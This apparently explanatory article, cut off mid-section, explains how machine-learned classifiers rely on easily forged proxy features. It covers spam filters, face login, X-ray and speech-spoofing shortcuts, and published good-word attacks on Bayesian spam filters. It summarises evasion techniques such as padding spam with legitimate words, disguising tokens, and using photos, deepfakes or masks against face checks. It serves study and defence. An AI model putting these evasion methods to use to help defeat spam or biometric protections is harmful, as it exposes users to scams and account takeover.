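# Weak proxy features in machine-learned classifiers and why they invite gaming, from spam filters to face authentication

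## Proxy features in spam filters and face login

A classifier is a learned rule that turns an input into a score and the score into a decision, such as whether to send a message to the junk folder or unlock a phone. Engineers collect examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the rule until its output matches those answers as often as possible. The procedure uses whatever properties correlate with the right answers, and many of these are only proxies. For example, the word "prize" often appears in spam, but it does not make a message spam. Someone who learns which proxies count can game the classifier by adding or removing them to get the decision they want, without changing the facts the decision is supposed to reflect.

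Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, trace research on this problem to 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a simple filter and leave it readable. Even earlier, another group had fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material.

### The two cases

A spam filter has to infer an unwanted purpose from an email's words, links and headers (the lines that record where the message came from and how it travelled). Spamhaus, an organization that publishes blocklists of spam sources, defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and sent in bulk, and says the issue is consent, not content. An advertisement, a scam and an offer of a free lunch all qualify if the recipients never agreed to get them. The same newsletter is therefore ordinary mail when it goes to people who signed up for it and spam when it goes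 to a purchased list of addresses, and a filter can't distinguish the two cases from the text alone.

A face login must infer from pixels whether the enrolled person is present and consents to the unlocking. Some systems use more than a flat picture. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the iPhone projects thousands of invisible dots to build a depth map of the face and also takes an infrared image. It converts both into a mathematical representation, known as a face embedding, and compares it with the stored one. Apple uses neural networks to match faces, detect fakes and check attention, which correspond roughly to identity, presence and consent. The correspondence is loosest for consent, because open eyes turned toward the phone suggest a willing owner, but an owner under threat also looks at the phone. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the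 rules this industry body uses to certify such systems, adopt a standard definition of fake detection, including a note that such detection cannot infer the person's intent.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The label is the true answer that the classifier tries to predict, such as "spam" or "this is the account holder". A feature is any property of the input that the score depends on, whether an engineer chose it or the training procedure found it. The score is a number, such as a measure of how closely a face resembles the enrolled one, and a threshold turns it into a yes or a no. The inputs at which the decision flips form the decision boundary. If a spam filter uses only two features, such as the number of links and the number of capital letters, each email is a point on a graph and the boundary is a line through the points. Gaming the filter means changing a spam email's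 features so that its point crosses the line, even though the email is still spam.

Spam filters and face login can both make false acceptances, which let spam into the inbox or a stranger into the phone, and false rejections, which junk a wanted message or lock out the owner. The false accept rate is the number of wrongly accepted impostor attempts divided by all impostor attempts, and the false reject rate is the same fraction for genuine attempts. A stricter threshold lowers the false accept rate but raises the false reject rate, so neither means much alone, and the FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to measure both at the same fixed threshold. Its top grade for login components, BioLevel 2+, requires fewer than 1 false acceptance in 10,000 and fewer than 5 false rejections in 100. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID below 1 in 1,000,000,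 but says it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

### Two meanings of a strong feature

A proxy feature predicts the label without being the property the label stands for. It is a weak proxy if it is easy to forge, meaning that an interested party can change it with little effort or expense, without changing the label or giving up their own aim. A weak proxy can still be "strong" in the usual sense, which is that its value has correlated well with the label in past data. For example, a phrase that has separated spam from wanted mail without error for ten years is still a weak proxy if a spammer can delete it in a minute.

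In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) measured how far the two kinds of strength can differ on a problem closely related to spam, detecting phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. They trained four types of classifier on a public collection of 11,055 sites, each described by 30 features marked suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Accuracy on sites held back from training ranged from 92.7 to 96.5 percent. They then rated the effort each change would take, from one unit for something a phishing campaign can do within a day to four units for something that takes weeks, such as building up real traffic. For each of 300 phishing sites that all four classifiers had caught, a search found the set of changes that would flip the decision with the least total effort.

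The median effort needed to evade each classifier was 2 units, even for the most accurate one. Between 82 and 96 percent of the changes fell on three features, which for one of the classifiers were the destinations of the page's links, its security certificate and the handling of its forms. The researchers also tried a reduced set of eight features, most of them hard to change, but left the certificate in. Nearly every lowest-effort evasion then began with the certificate, and this one weak proxy was enough to keep the median at 2 units.

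The figure of 2 should not be taken as a measurement of what phishing costs, because the researchers estimated the costs themselves, the data date from 2015, and the search altered entries in a table rather than live web pages. The pattern is more robust than the figure, since doubling the cost of the low-cost changes doubled the median but the same three features still ranked highest.

Past data record what senders did, so they can't show how hard a feature would have been to forge. Someone who knows the field has to estimate that. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which covers the detection of spam links on Twitter, sorts changes into negligible, low, medium and high cost. The ranking depends partly on money, since a new domain name costs less than a new server. It also depends on whether the attack would still work after the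 change. A website that secretly mines cryptocurrency, for example, cannot drop its mining code and still mine. The ranking also accounts for whether a change makes the attacker more conspicuous and whether it adds or removes something, since adding a harmless component to a malicious program is easier than removing one it needs.

The FIDO Alliance has a comparable scale for faces. Level A fakes take less than a day and require no skill and only ordinary equipment; Level B fakes take up to a week and require some proficiency; Level C fakes take longer and require experts and special equipment. The table combines these sources, ordered from least to most effort within each case.

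| Case | Feature | What forging it takes | Forging cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Wording of the message | Misspelling telltale words, adding harmless ones | Negligible |
| Spam | Domain name in the links | Registering a new name | Low |
| Spam | Address of the hosting server | Renting and maintaining another server | Medium |
| Spam | Age and traffic of the linked site | Waiting, and attracting real visitors | Weeks to months |
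| Face | Appearance in a flat image | A photo from social media, on paper or a screen | Level A |
| Face | Blinking and movement | A cheap tool that animates one photo, or a video of the person | Level A to B |
| Face | Rough relief of the face | A paper mask made from a sharp photo | Level B |
| Face | Detailed shape and skin-like surface | A silicone mask | Level C |

Positions in such a ranking change over time. In 2023 the Alliance added deepfake videos to its tests, and a video of a face blinking and smiling, animated from a single photograph, now counts as Level A. Whether a cost is low also depends on what the attacker gains. A spammer can use one new domain name for a whole campaign, while a silicone mask unlocks only one person's phone.

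### Cause, effect and common cause

Anyone can change a feature without changing the label because of how the two came to be correlated. This correlation can arise in three basic ways.

A feature can help cause the label. For example, a bulk message stops being spam if the recipient gives permission for it. Changing a causal feature can change the true label, so a rule that rewards the change may lead to real improvement instead of gaming.

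A feature can also be an effect of the label. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the example of handwriting, where a person's intention to write a 7 drives the hand that produces the image. A program that reads the digit infers the cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction.

A proxy feature can also predict its target because a third factor causes both. Low air pressure brings a storm and moves the barometer, so the barometer predicts the storm, but moving the needle by hand does not prevent it. A face login could learn a similar correlation from the background. If an owner mostly unlocks the phone at home, that routine puts both the owner and the kitchen wall in front of the camera, and the login could treat the wall as evidence of identity.

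The differences hardly matter for plain prediction, but they do matter once somebody intervenes. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the number of storks may help to predict the birth rate, but that adding storks will not raise it. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) makes the same argument for images, that a predictor can be highly accurate on observed data and completely wrong about what happens when someone manipulates the picture.

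In both spam filtering and face login, nearly all the features are effects of what the classifier is meant to detect. The sender's purpose produces the wording, the links and the choice of server, and the owner's presence produces the pixels. Nothing in a photograph makes the person in front of the camera the owner, and the one clearly causal feature of spam, the recipient's permission, is usually missing from the message. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) observes that most machine learning tasks infer causes from effects. Changing an effect does not change its cause, so a spammer who rewrites a message in the style of a bank statement is still sending spam.

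There is a further difficulty, visible in the mathematics. Write Y for the label and X for the features. A filter needs P(Y|X), the probability of spam given the features, and Bayes' rule builds it from two parts:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

P(Y) is the overall share of spam, and P(X|Y) describes how spam and wanted mail typically look. Schölkopf and colleagues treat P(X|Y) as a mechanism that stays the same when P(Y) changes, which is plausible for a natural process that does not adapt to its inputs. If the only change is that spam becomes more common, the operator can insert the new share and recompute. But spammers have a motive to change their wording, and when they do, P(X|Y) changes and correcting the share of spam does not repair the filter.

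Some effects are hard to fake: a silicone mask imitates an effect of the owner's presence, but takes experts more than a week to make. Gaming is possible because the features are effects of what the classifier is meant to detect, though whether it is worthwhile depends on how hard those effects are to forge.

### Goodhart's law

The same problem arises in monetary policy, where the economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four types, two of which can occur without anyone manipulating the proxy. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting the highest values also selects for high noise. In the extremal variant, very high values may lie in a range where the old relationship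 never held.

In the causal variant, the regulator, meaning the party that relies on the proxy, breaks the link by intervening. The simplest form is metric manipulation, where someone changes the measure directly and nothing else, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. A mail provider would do this if it treated an unsubscribe link as a sign of honest mail and then required every sender to include one. In the adversarial variant, which includes spam and face login, another agent with its own goals breaks the link, and may use any of the other mechanisms to do so. The spammer's edit is metric manipulation by an opponent. It is harder to deal with than a regulator's mistake because the provider can withdraw its own bad requirement, but spammers will adapt to the next rule as well.

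### Testing for accidents and testing for attacks

A face login system's false acceptance rate measures accidental matches. Under the FIDO Alliance's rules, a laboratory measures this rate by comparing recordings of test subjects with the stored references of other subjects. The test subjects are "zero-effort" impostors, who simply present their own faces, and the Alliance warns that the resulting rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. Attacks are measured separately, as the share of presentations of a given kind of fake that the system accepts. At BioLevel 2+, the limit for that share is 7 percent, which is 700 times the 0.01 percent limit for zero-effort impostors.

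The two numbers differ because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. A weakness that ordinary use would expose once in 10,000 attempts becomes a large problem if somebody can find it and exploit it at will. Testing on ordinary data can also make the wrong product look better. Biggio and Roli plot the accuracy of two hypothetical classifiers against the strength of an attack, and the one that leads when there is no attack falls behind as the attack grows stronger. They recommend that designers simulate attacks before release.

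Such a simulation has to assume something about what the attacker knows. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, covers the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, which is the worst case for the designer. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, as when a spammer sends test messages to his own account. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks a spam filter knows that it sorts mail and has some idea of which changes could affect the result.

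Hiding a classifier's internals from attackers may protect it less than its owner hopes. Allagan and colleagues repeated their phishing experiment with simulated attackers who could only submit altered sites and see the verdict, up to a limit of 50, 100 or 500 tries. When the classifier used the full set of features and the attacker was allowed two units of alteration, these limits raised the share of phishing sites still caught by at most eight percentage points.

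## Why training favors proxies that are easy to fake

### What training minimizes

A training procedure looks for the rule that makes the smallest errors, on average, on a set of past examples. Suppose there are n examples. Let xᵢ be the features of example i, yᵢ its label, and f the rule that turns features into a score. A loss function ℓ gives each score a penalty that grows with its distance from the true label, and training searches for the f with the lowest average:

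L(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This formula doesn't include how hard a feature is to fake. If domain names became free, spammers could change them more easily, but the stored examples would stay the same. Every rule would have the same average loss as before, so training would produce the same filter.

The usual test has the same gap, because engineers measure accuracy on examples they held back at random from the same collection. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a good result on this test guarantees good performance only on future data from the same distribution. Spammers change that distribution when they react to the filter.

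The formula does not take into account how hard a feature is to fake. Weak proxies get large weights because they often predict well until somebody has a reason to change them.

### Two features, one of them free to forge

Suppose a spam filter uses two features, each of which has the value "spam" or "legitimate". Feature A, perhaps the age and traffic of the linked site, matches the true label 80 percent of the time and is hard to forge. Feature B, perhaps the wording, matches it 90 percent of the time and takes no effort to forge. Half of all mail is spam. The features are independent given the label, so among spam emails, and likewise among legitimate ones, an error in A doesn't change the chance of an error in B.

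Feature A has the value "spam" in 80 percent of spam and 20 percent of wanted mail, so by Bayes' rule that value multiplies the odds of spam by 4. For B the factor is 90/10, or 9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, with weights of ln 4 (about 1.39) for A and ln 9 (about 2.20) for B. The filter adds a feature's weight if its value is "spam" and subtracts it if the value is "legitimate", then junks the email if the total is above zero.

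| Value of A | Value of B | Share of spam | Share of wanted mail | Odds of spam | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Spam | 72% | 2% | 36 to 1 | Junk |
| Legitimate | Spam | 18% | 8% | 9 to 4 | Junk |
| Spam | Legitimate | 8% | 18% | 4 to 9 | Deliver |
| Legitimate | Legitimate | 2% | 72% | 1 to 36 | Deliver |

In both rows where the features conflict, the filter follows B. It is therefore right 90 percent of the time, as often as with B alone, and A affects only the filter's confidence. Log loss, a common loss function, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true label. Its average here is 0.25 with both features, 0.33 with B alone and 0.50 with A alone, so a procedure that minimizes it will use B.

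Now suppose every spammer sets B to "legitimate". All spam moves into the bottom two rows, and the filter catches none of it. The filter still junks 10 percent of wanted mail, so its users would be better off without it. A alone would still catch 80 percent of the spam, though it would junk 20 percent of wanted mail. On the old data, however, the filter with B looked better because it scored 90 percent, compared with 80 percent for A alone.

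### Shortcuts, simplicity and chance

Training favors B in this example because B predicts better. Often several features predict about equally well, and researchers still describe what happens then with terms from three 2020 papers.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with this layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Position and shape fitted the training pictures equally well, so nothing in those pictures favored shape, the rule the researchers intended. A face login that uses the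 owner's kitchen wall to recognize the owner has learned the same kind of rule. Some shortcuts are fine-grained patterns that people can hardly see, known in research on adversarial examples as non-robust features.

A shortcut isn't necessarily a weak proxy, because some shortcuts are costly to forge and fail only when conditions happen to change.

When several features are adequate for a task, the one a network uses depends partly on how simple they are. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, and zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100 percent accuracy from the digit alone, and swapping the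 photographs at random had no effect on their output. The photographs were also informative, as a network trained only on them reached 95.4 percent.

In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues combined a simple feature that could give at most 95 percent accuracy with several complex ones that each allowed 100 percent. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100 percent. Networks trained on all the features used only the simple one and got about 5 percent of test cases wrong. They were able to learn a rule with a lower loss, but the training procedure, which improves the rule in small steps, did not find it.

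These datasets were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that misleading features in real data tend to be simple. A simple feature also isn't always easy to fake. A website's age is a single number with a single cutoff, but it takes months to fake. Still, many of the easiest features to change in spam, such as the presence of one word, are also among the simplest, and the bias toward simple features makes a classifier more likely to rely on them.

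Chance also affects which rule a classifier learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different rules that do equally well on held-back data. They trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, 50 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

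D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases like A and B, where every rule with the lowest loss has to use the fragile feature. Under underspecification, an equally accurate rule without that feature may exist, but training isn't guaranteed to find it. Two spam filters with the same test score could therefore rely on different weak proxies, and a developer could not identify those proxies from the score.

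### Larger pretrained models

All three papers studied networks much smaller than today's. Larger models trained on far more data still rely on shortcuts, to varying degrees.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on MNLI, a benchmark that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They deleted every noun, which leaves many items hard or impossible for people to answer. The seven models that answer directly kept between 36 and 70 percent of their above-chance performance. On ANLI, a benchmark whose items people wrote to fool strong models, the same models kept 14 to 29 percent. Size made little difference on MNLI, where two versions of one model with 7 and 32 billion parameters kept 68 and 70 percent.

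The models might have seen MNLI during training, so the researchers also built 368 new items. For most of these, two language models outside the test wrote a second sentence to pair with a recent one from Wikipedia, and volunteers checked the answers. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items written to avoid its known cues, such as "not" in contradictions. When the researchers instead deleted the small grammatical words that carry these cues, the advantage reversed. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers and kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI (38 and 43 percent). This may mean that reasoning helps, but the result comes from one model and 400 items per benchmark.

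Image models can pick up cues that people don't notice. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each ImageNet class its own image-compression setting and varied how many of the class's images had that setting. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, the trained network did worse on ordinary test images and better on test images with the same link. A test drawn from the same source as the training data would therefore have shown an improvement. Real image collections already contain weaker links between class and compression. A larger version of ImageNet has stronger links than the standard version, and networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression.

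*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes 124 misleading cues collected from photographs, such as an umbrella that leads a model to answer "rainy" under a sunny sky. All 15 image-and-text models tested scored below random guessing on the original photographs. That result overstates the problem, because the researchers chose the photographs from the mistakes of one of those models, GPT-4o, and newer models have since replaced most of the 15. The models did somewhat better on new images made with the same cues, but still scored at least 30 points lower than on ordinary questions.

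### Texture, hospitals and silence

Three experiments show in more detail how a training set determines what a classifier relies on.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and four image networks on 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 percent of the time. The researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81 percent of the time.

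Later work disputes that networks prefer texture as such. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) illustrates that the "texture" in these mixed images sometimes includes outlines of the other object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that just removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores as much as training on repainted images did. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and color separately instead of setting them against each other, and found that the networks relied mostly on local shape, though newer designs did so less. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds a preference for texture in standard networks, but it uses the same kind of mixed images.

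In a 2018 result that doesn't depend on mixed images, a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10 percent of repainted ones. Small local details, whether we call them texture or local shape, were enough to score well on much of the original collection.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed that a network can use where a chest X-ray was taken to improve its pneumonia predictions. The study used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network scores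 a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than one without; guessing gives 0.5.

A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that used only the hospital's pneumonia rate, and not the image, scored 0.861 on the two-system test. When each system was tested separately, so that the hospital gave no information, the network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images.

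To test the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network scored 0.739 on the two systems and 0.732 on Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two systems and 0.641 on Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gain on the two systems is large and clear.

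Accounts of this study often mention a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital and found that it responded to the token. The token wasn't necessary, though, since most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The third case involves an adversary. Detectors of synthetic speech protect voice logins much as liveness checks protect face logins, and many researchers train them on a public collection called ASVspoof 2019. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the genuine recordings in this collection have longer silences at the start and end than most of the fakes, probably because developers usually trim silence from the recordings they use to train speech synthesizers.

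The researchers gave a small network a single number per recording, the length of the opening silence. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was 15.1 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A larger network trained on complete recordings had an equal error rate of 7.35 percent on unaltered test recordings and 35.32 percent after the researchers trimmed the silence from the test recordings only. The larger network had learned something about speech, but much of its accuracy came from the silence, which a forger can easily change.

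Pretraining has not removed the silence shortcut. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal representations of WavLM, a model pretrained on 960 hours of speech. Trimming silence from only the test recordings raised the equal error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on which of WavLM's 12 layers the classifier used. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) describes the same silence in FakeAVCeleb, a collection of fake videos.

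### When a proxy is legitimate evidence

All these features can reasonably be seen as legitimate evidence. If a third of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, a doctor should look at the next one with more suspicion, and a classifier that ignores the hospital will make more mistakes. Müller and colleagues accept even silence as evidence, because a recorded silence contains faint traces of the room and the microphone that a synthesizer may fail to imitate, but they object to using its length. Giving up such cues can also worsen performance on ordinary inputs. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on images with misleading cues, its accuracy on cues it had not seen before rose from 35.2 to 78.4 percent, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14 percent.

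The objection holds as long as the correlation stays the same in use. Stojnić and colleagues say that whether a shortcut is harmful depends on this condition. The correlation can break without any adversary. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks contained real information, perhaps more than the picture did, but they would be missing if the classifier saw the patient before the doctor had decided which spots were suspicious. A stable correlation can still be useless. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could detect a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. This would work in any hospital for treated patients, but not for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

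When spammers can adapt, the value of B depends on how many of them do. In the example of A and B, let q be the share of spammers who set B to "legitimate". The filter misses all of their spam and still catches 90 percent of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 − 0.45q. The accuracy of A alone stays at 0.8. Keeping B therefore gives higher accuracy as long as q is below two ninths, or about 22 percent.

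For the X-rays, q is close to zero, since patients gain nothing by making an image look like it came from another hospital. For spam, q depends on the filter itself. As long as no filter uses the wording, spammers have no reason to disguise it, and B looks excellent in the data. Once a large mail provider gives B the deciding weight, every spammer who finds out has a reason to change the wording. Since forging B takes no effort, q can rise to two ninths or higher.

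## How spam filters score words and how spammers change the score

A naive Bayes filter relies mainly on a message's wording, which was easy to forge in the example above. Researchers first applied this method to spam in 1998, and Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) describes a well-known version in enough detail to follow each step.

### How Graham's filter works

Graham, a programmer, had spent about six months writing rules by hand. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of his other mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. He then used a program that counted words to find the ones that distinguished spam from legitimate mail.

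The program starts with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It splits each message into tokens, which are strings of letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs, and it includes the headers and the formatting code that readers don't see. For each token it counts the occurrences in spam (b) and in legitimate mail (g). With S spam messages and L legitimate ones, the token's spam probability is

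p = (b/S) / (b/S + 2g/L)

A token that occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail gets 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91. Graham doubled the legitimate count because losing a real message is worse than receiving spam. He also ignored very rare tokens and kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no single token could decide how a message was classified. A token the filter has never seen gets 0.4, a value he chose by trial and error.

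When a new email arrives, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are farthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p₁₅) / (p₁ · p₂ · … · p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − p₁₅))

If P is above 0.9, the filter classifies the email as junk. Graham found that the exact threshold hardly matters because few emails end up in the middle of the range.

On his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate ones. It also found that the token "ff0000", the code for bright red text, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term, which he would not have thought of. But the token is a very weak proxy, since a spammer can choose another color in seconds.

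### The arithmetic of adding and disguising words

A standard naive Bayes filter multiplies the evidence from all the words in a message, not just the fifteen most telling ones. It starts with the prior odds, the ratio of spam to legitimate mail overall, and multiplies them by one likelihood ratio per word:

odds of spam = P(spam)/P(legitimate) · P(w₁|spam)/P(w₁|legitimate) · P(w₂|spam)/P(w₂|legitimate) · …

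The method is called "naive" because it assumes words are independent given the label, as features A and B were in the earlier example.

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the prior odds are 1. An email contains three words that are 20, 10 and 5 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The odds that it is spam are 20 × 10 × 5, or 1,000 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9 percent. The spammer then keeps the same offer but adds five words that are each three times as common in legitimate mail. Each added word divides the odds by 3, so all five divide them by 243. That leaves odds of about 4.1 to 1, or 80 percent, and a filter with a 90 percent threshold delivers the email.

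The spammer could instead disguise the two most damaging words so that the filter doesn't recognize them. If the filter ignores unknown words, only the factor of 5 remains.

| Version of the email | Odds of spam | Probability | Decision at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | Junk |
| Five good words added | 4.1 to 1 | 80% | Deliver |
| Two spam words disguised | 5 to 1 | 83% | Deliver |
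| Both changes | 1 to 49 | 2% | Deliver |

Adding good words works because the filter has no feature that measures whether they relate to the offer. Enough of them will outweigh the rest of the email, however bad it looks.

Graham's limit of fifteen tokens makes this harder. His first example of a spam email had more than fifteen tokens with a probability of 0.99, so a word only three times as common in legitimate mail would never be among the fifteen. In his *Plan for Spam FAQ*, Graham gives this as the reason stuffing an email with neutral words should fail. A strongly good word helps the spammer because it counts in the email's favor and can push a spam word out of the fifteen. One spam message got through his filter by luck because twelve of its fifteen most telling tokens pointed to legitimate mail, including "perl", "python" and a friend's surname.

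Those words would have been useless against most other people's filters. Graham therefore wanted each user's filter to be trained on that user's own mail, so that spammers could not know which words to add. The same word can be a weak proxy in a shared filter and a fairly strong one in a personal filter, because having to find the word makes it harder to forge.

### Good-word attacks in 2004 and 2005

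People disagreed about whether spammers could beat such filters by adding extra words. Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that the answers corresponded to the companies' products. Two companies with other kinds of filters claimed that the method worked, while Graham and a company with a Bayesian filter claimed it didn't.

Graham-Cumming tested his own filter, POPFile, in 2004. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04 percent of the altered copies got through. He then sent 10,000 copies to a single user and used a remote image to learn which ones arrived. This feedback revealed a small set of words that could get a spam message delivered. He considered the method impractical because it took thousands of messages to learn how to reach one person, and blocking remote images would stop it.

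Wittel and Wu tested two other filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004). They made 1,000 variants of one short advertisement for spyware removal for each number of added words, from 10 to 400. CRM114 caught every variant. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did so for 984 of the 1,000 variants with 50 common English words added. With 100 added, it classified 943 as legitimate. Random dictionary words were less effective against SpamBayes, which classified 858 variants as legitimate when 400 were added.

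Wittel and Wu then trained SpamBayes on the original advertisement. With 100 common words added, it still classified 735 variants as legitimate, and with 200 it classified all of them as legitimate. The extra training had given the filter more information about the offer, but none about the added words. The test used only one advertisement, and Graham-Cumming also reports the criticism that the emails had minimal headers, although most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers.

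The most systematic of these early studies is Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Both filters add up a weight for each word, but maximum entropy chooses the weights to predict the labels as well as possible, instead of calculating each one from its own counts. The filters were shared across users because each user had labeled too few messages to train a personal one. Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged 10 percent of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attribute partly to users' labeling mistakes.

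They then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. The table shows the most effective word list of each kind.

| Words added | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Made the spam easier to catch | Made the spam easier to catch |
| Words common in ordinary English | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
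| Words found by sending test messages to the filter | 29 | 9 |

Random words backfired because so many spammers were already using them that a random word had become a sign of spam. The lists in the third row required no access to the filter, because Lowd and Meek built them by comparing a public archive of spam with public collections of news articles and online discussions. The figures for these lists were calculated from the filters' weights rather than measured on real mail, so they show how far the score would move for a typical message.

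The maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent fewer spam messages than the naive Bayes filter on ordinary mail, but it was more vulnerable once an attacker could test words against it. The word that counted most toward classifying a message as legitimate had almost five times the effect in the maximum entropy filter as its counterpart in the naive Bayes filter, relative to the score change needed to get a typical spam message through.

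The only effective defense that Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. They attacked both filters with lists of 1,000 good words, adding words to each spam message until it got through or had 100 extra words. Depending on the list, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63 or 87 percent less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99 percent less. They then retrained the filters on a separate set of messages altered in the same way. The retrained filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, or slightly more, even when it contained the added words.

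Unlike Wittel and Wu, Lowd and Meek had trained on the padded messages, so the padding words lost their value. But the simulated spammers kept using the old word lists. Lowd and Meek call the experiment preliminary and say they "assume (and hope!)" that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

Retraining can also make a filter treat ordinary words as signs of spam. In a 2004 experiment that Graham-Cumming describes, three researchers put common English words into the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in another. Lowd and Meek saw no such damage, perhaps because they had far more training data and chose how heavily to weight the altered messages.

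### Misspellings, lookalike letters and invisible characters

Spammers can disguise a word to interfere with an earlier step, in which the filter splits the text into tokens. A person reads "acc0unt" as "account", but a program that compares strings of characters treats it as a different word. Spammers can misspell a word, replace a letter with a similar one from another alphabet, or insert something that the mail program doesn't display.

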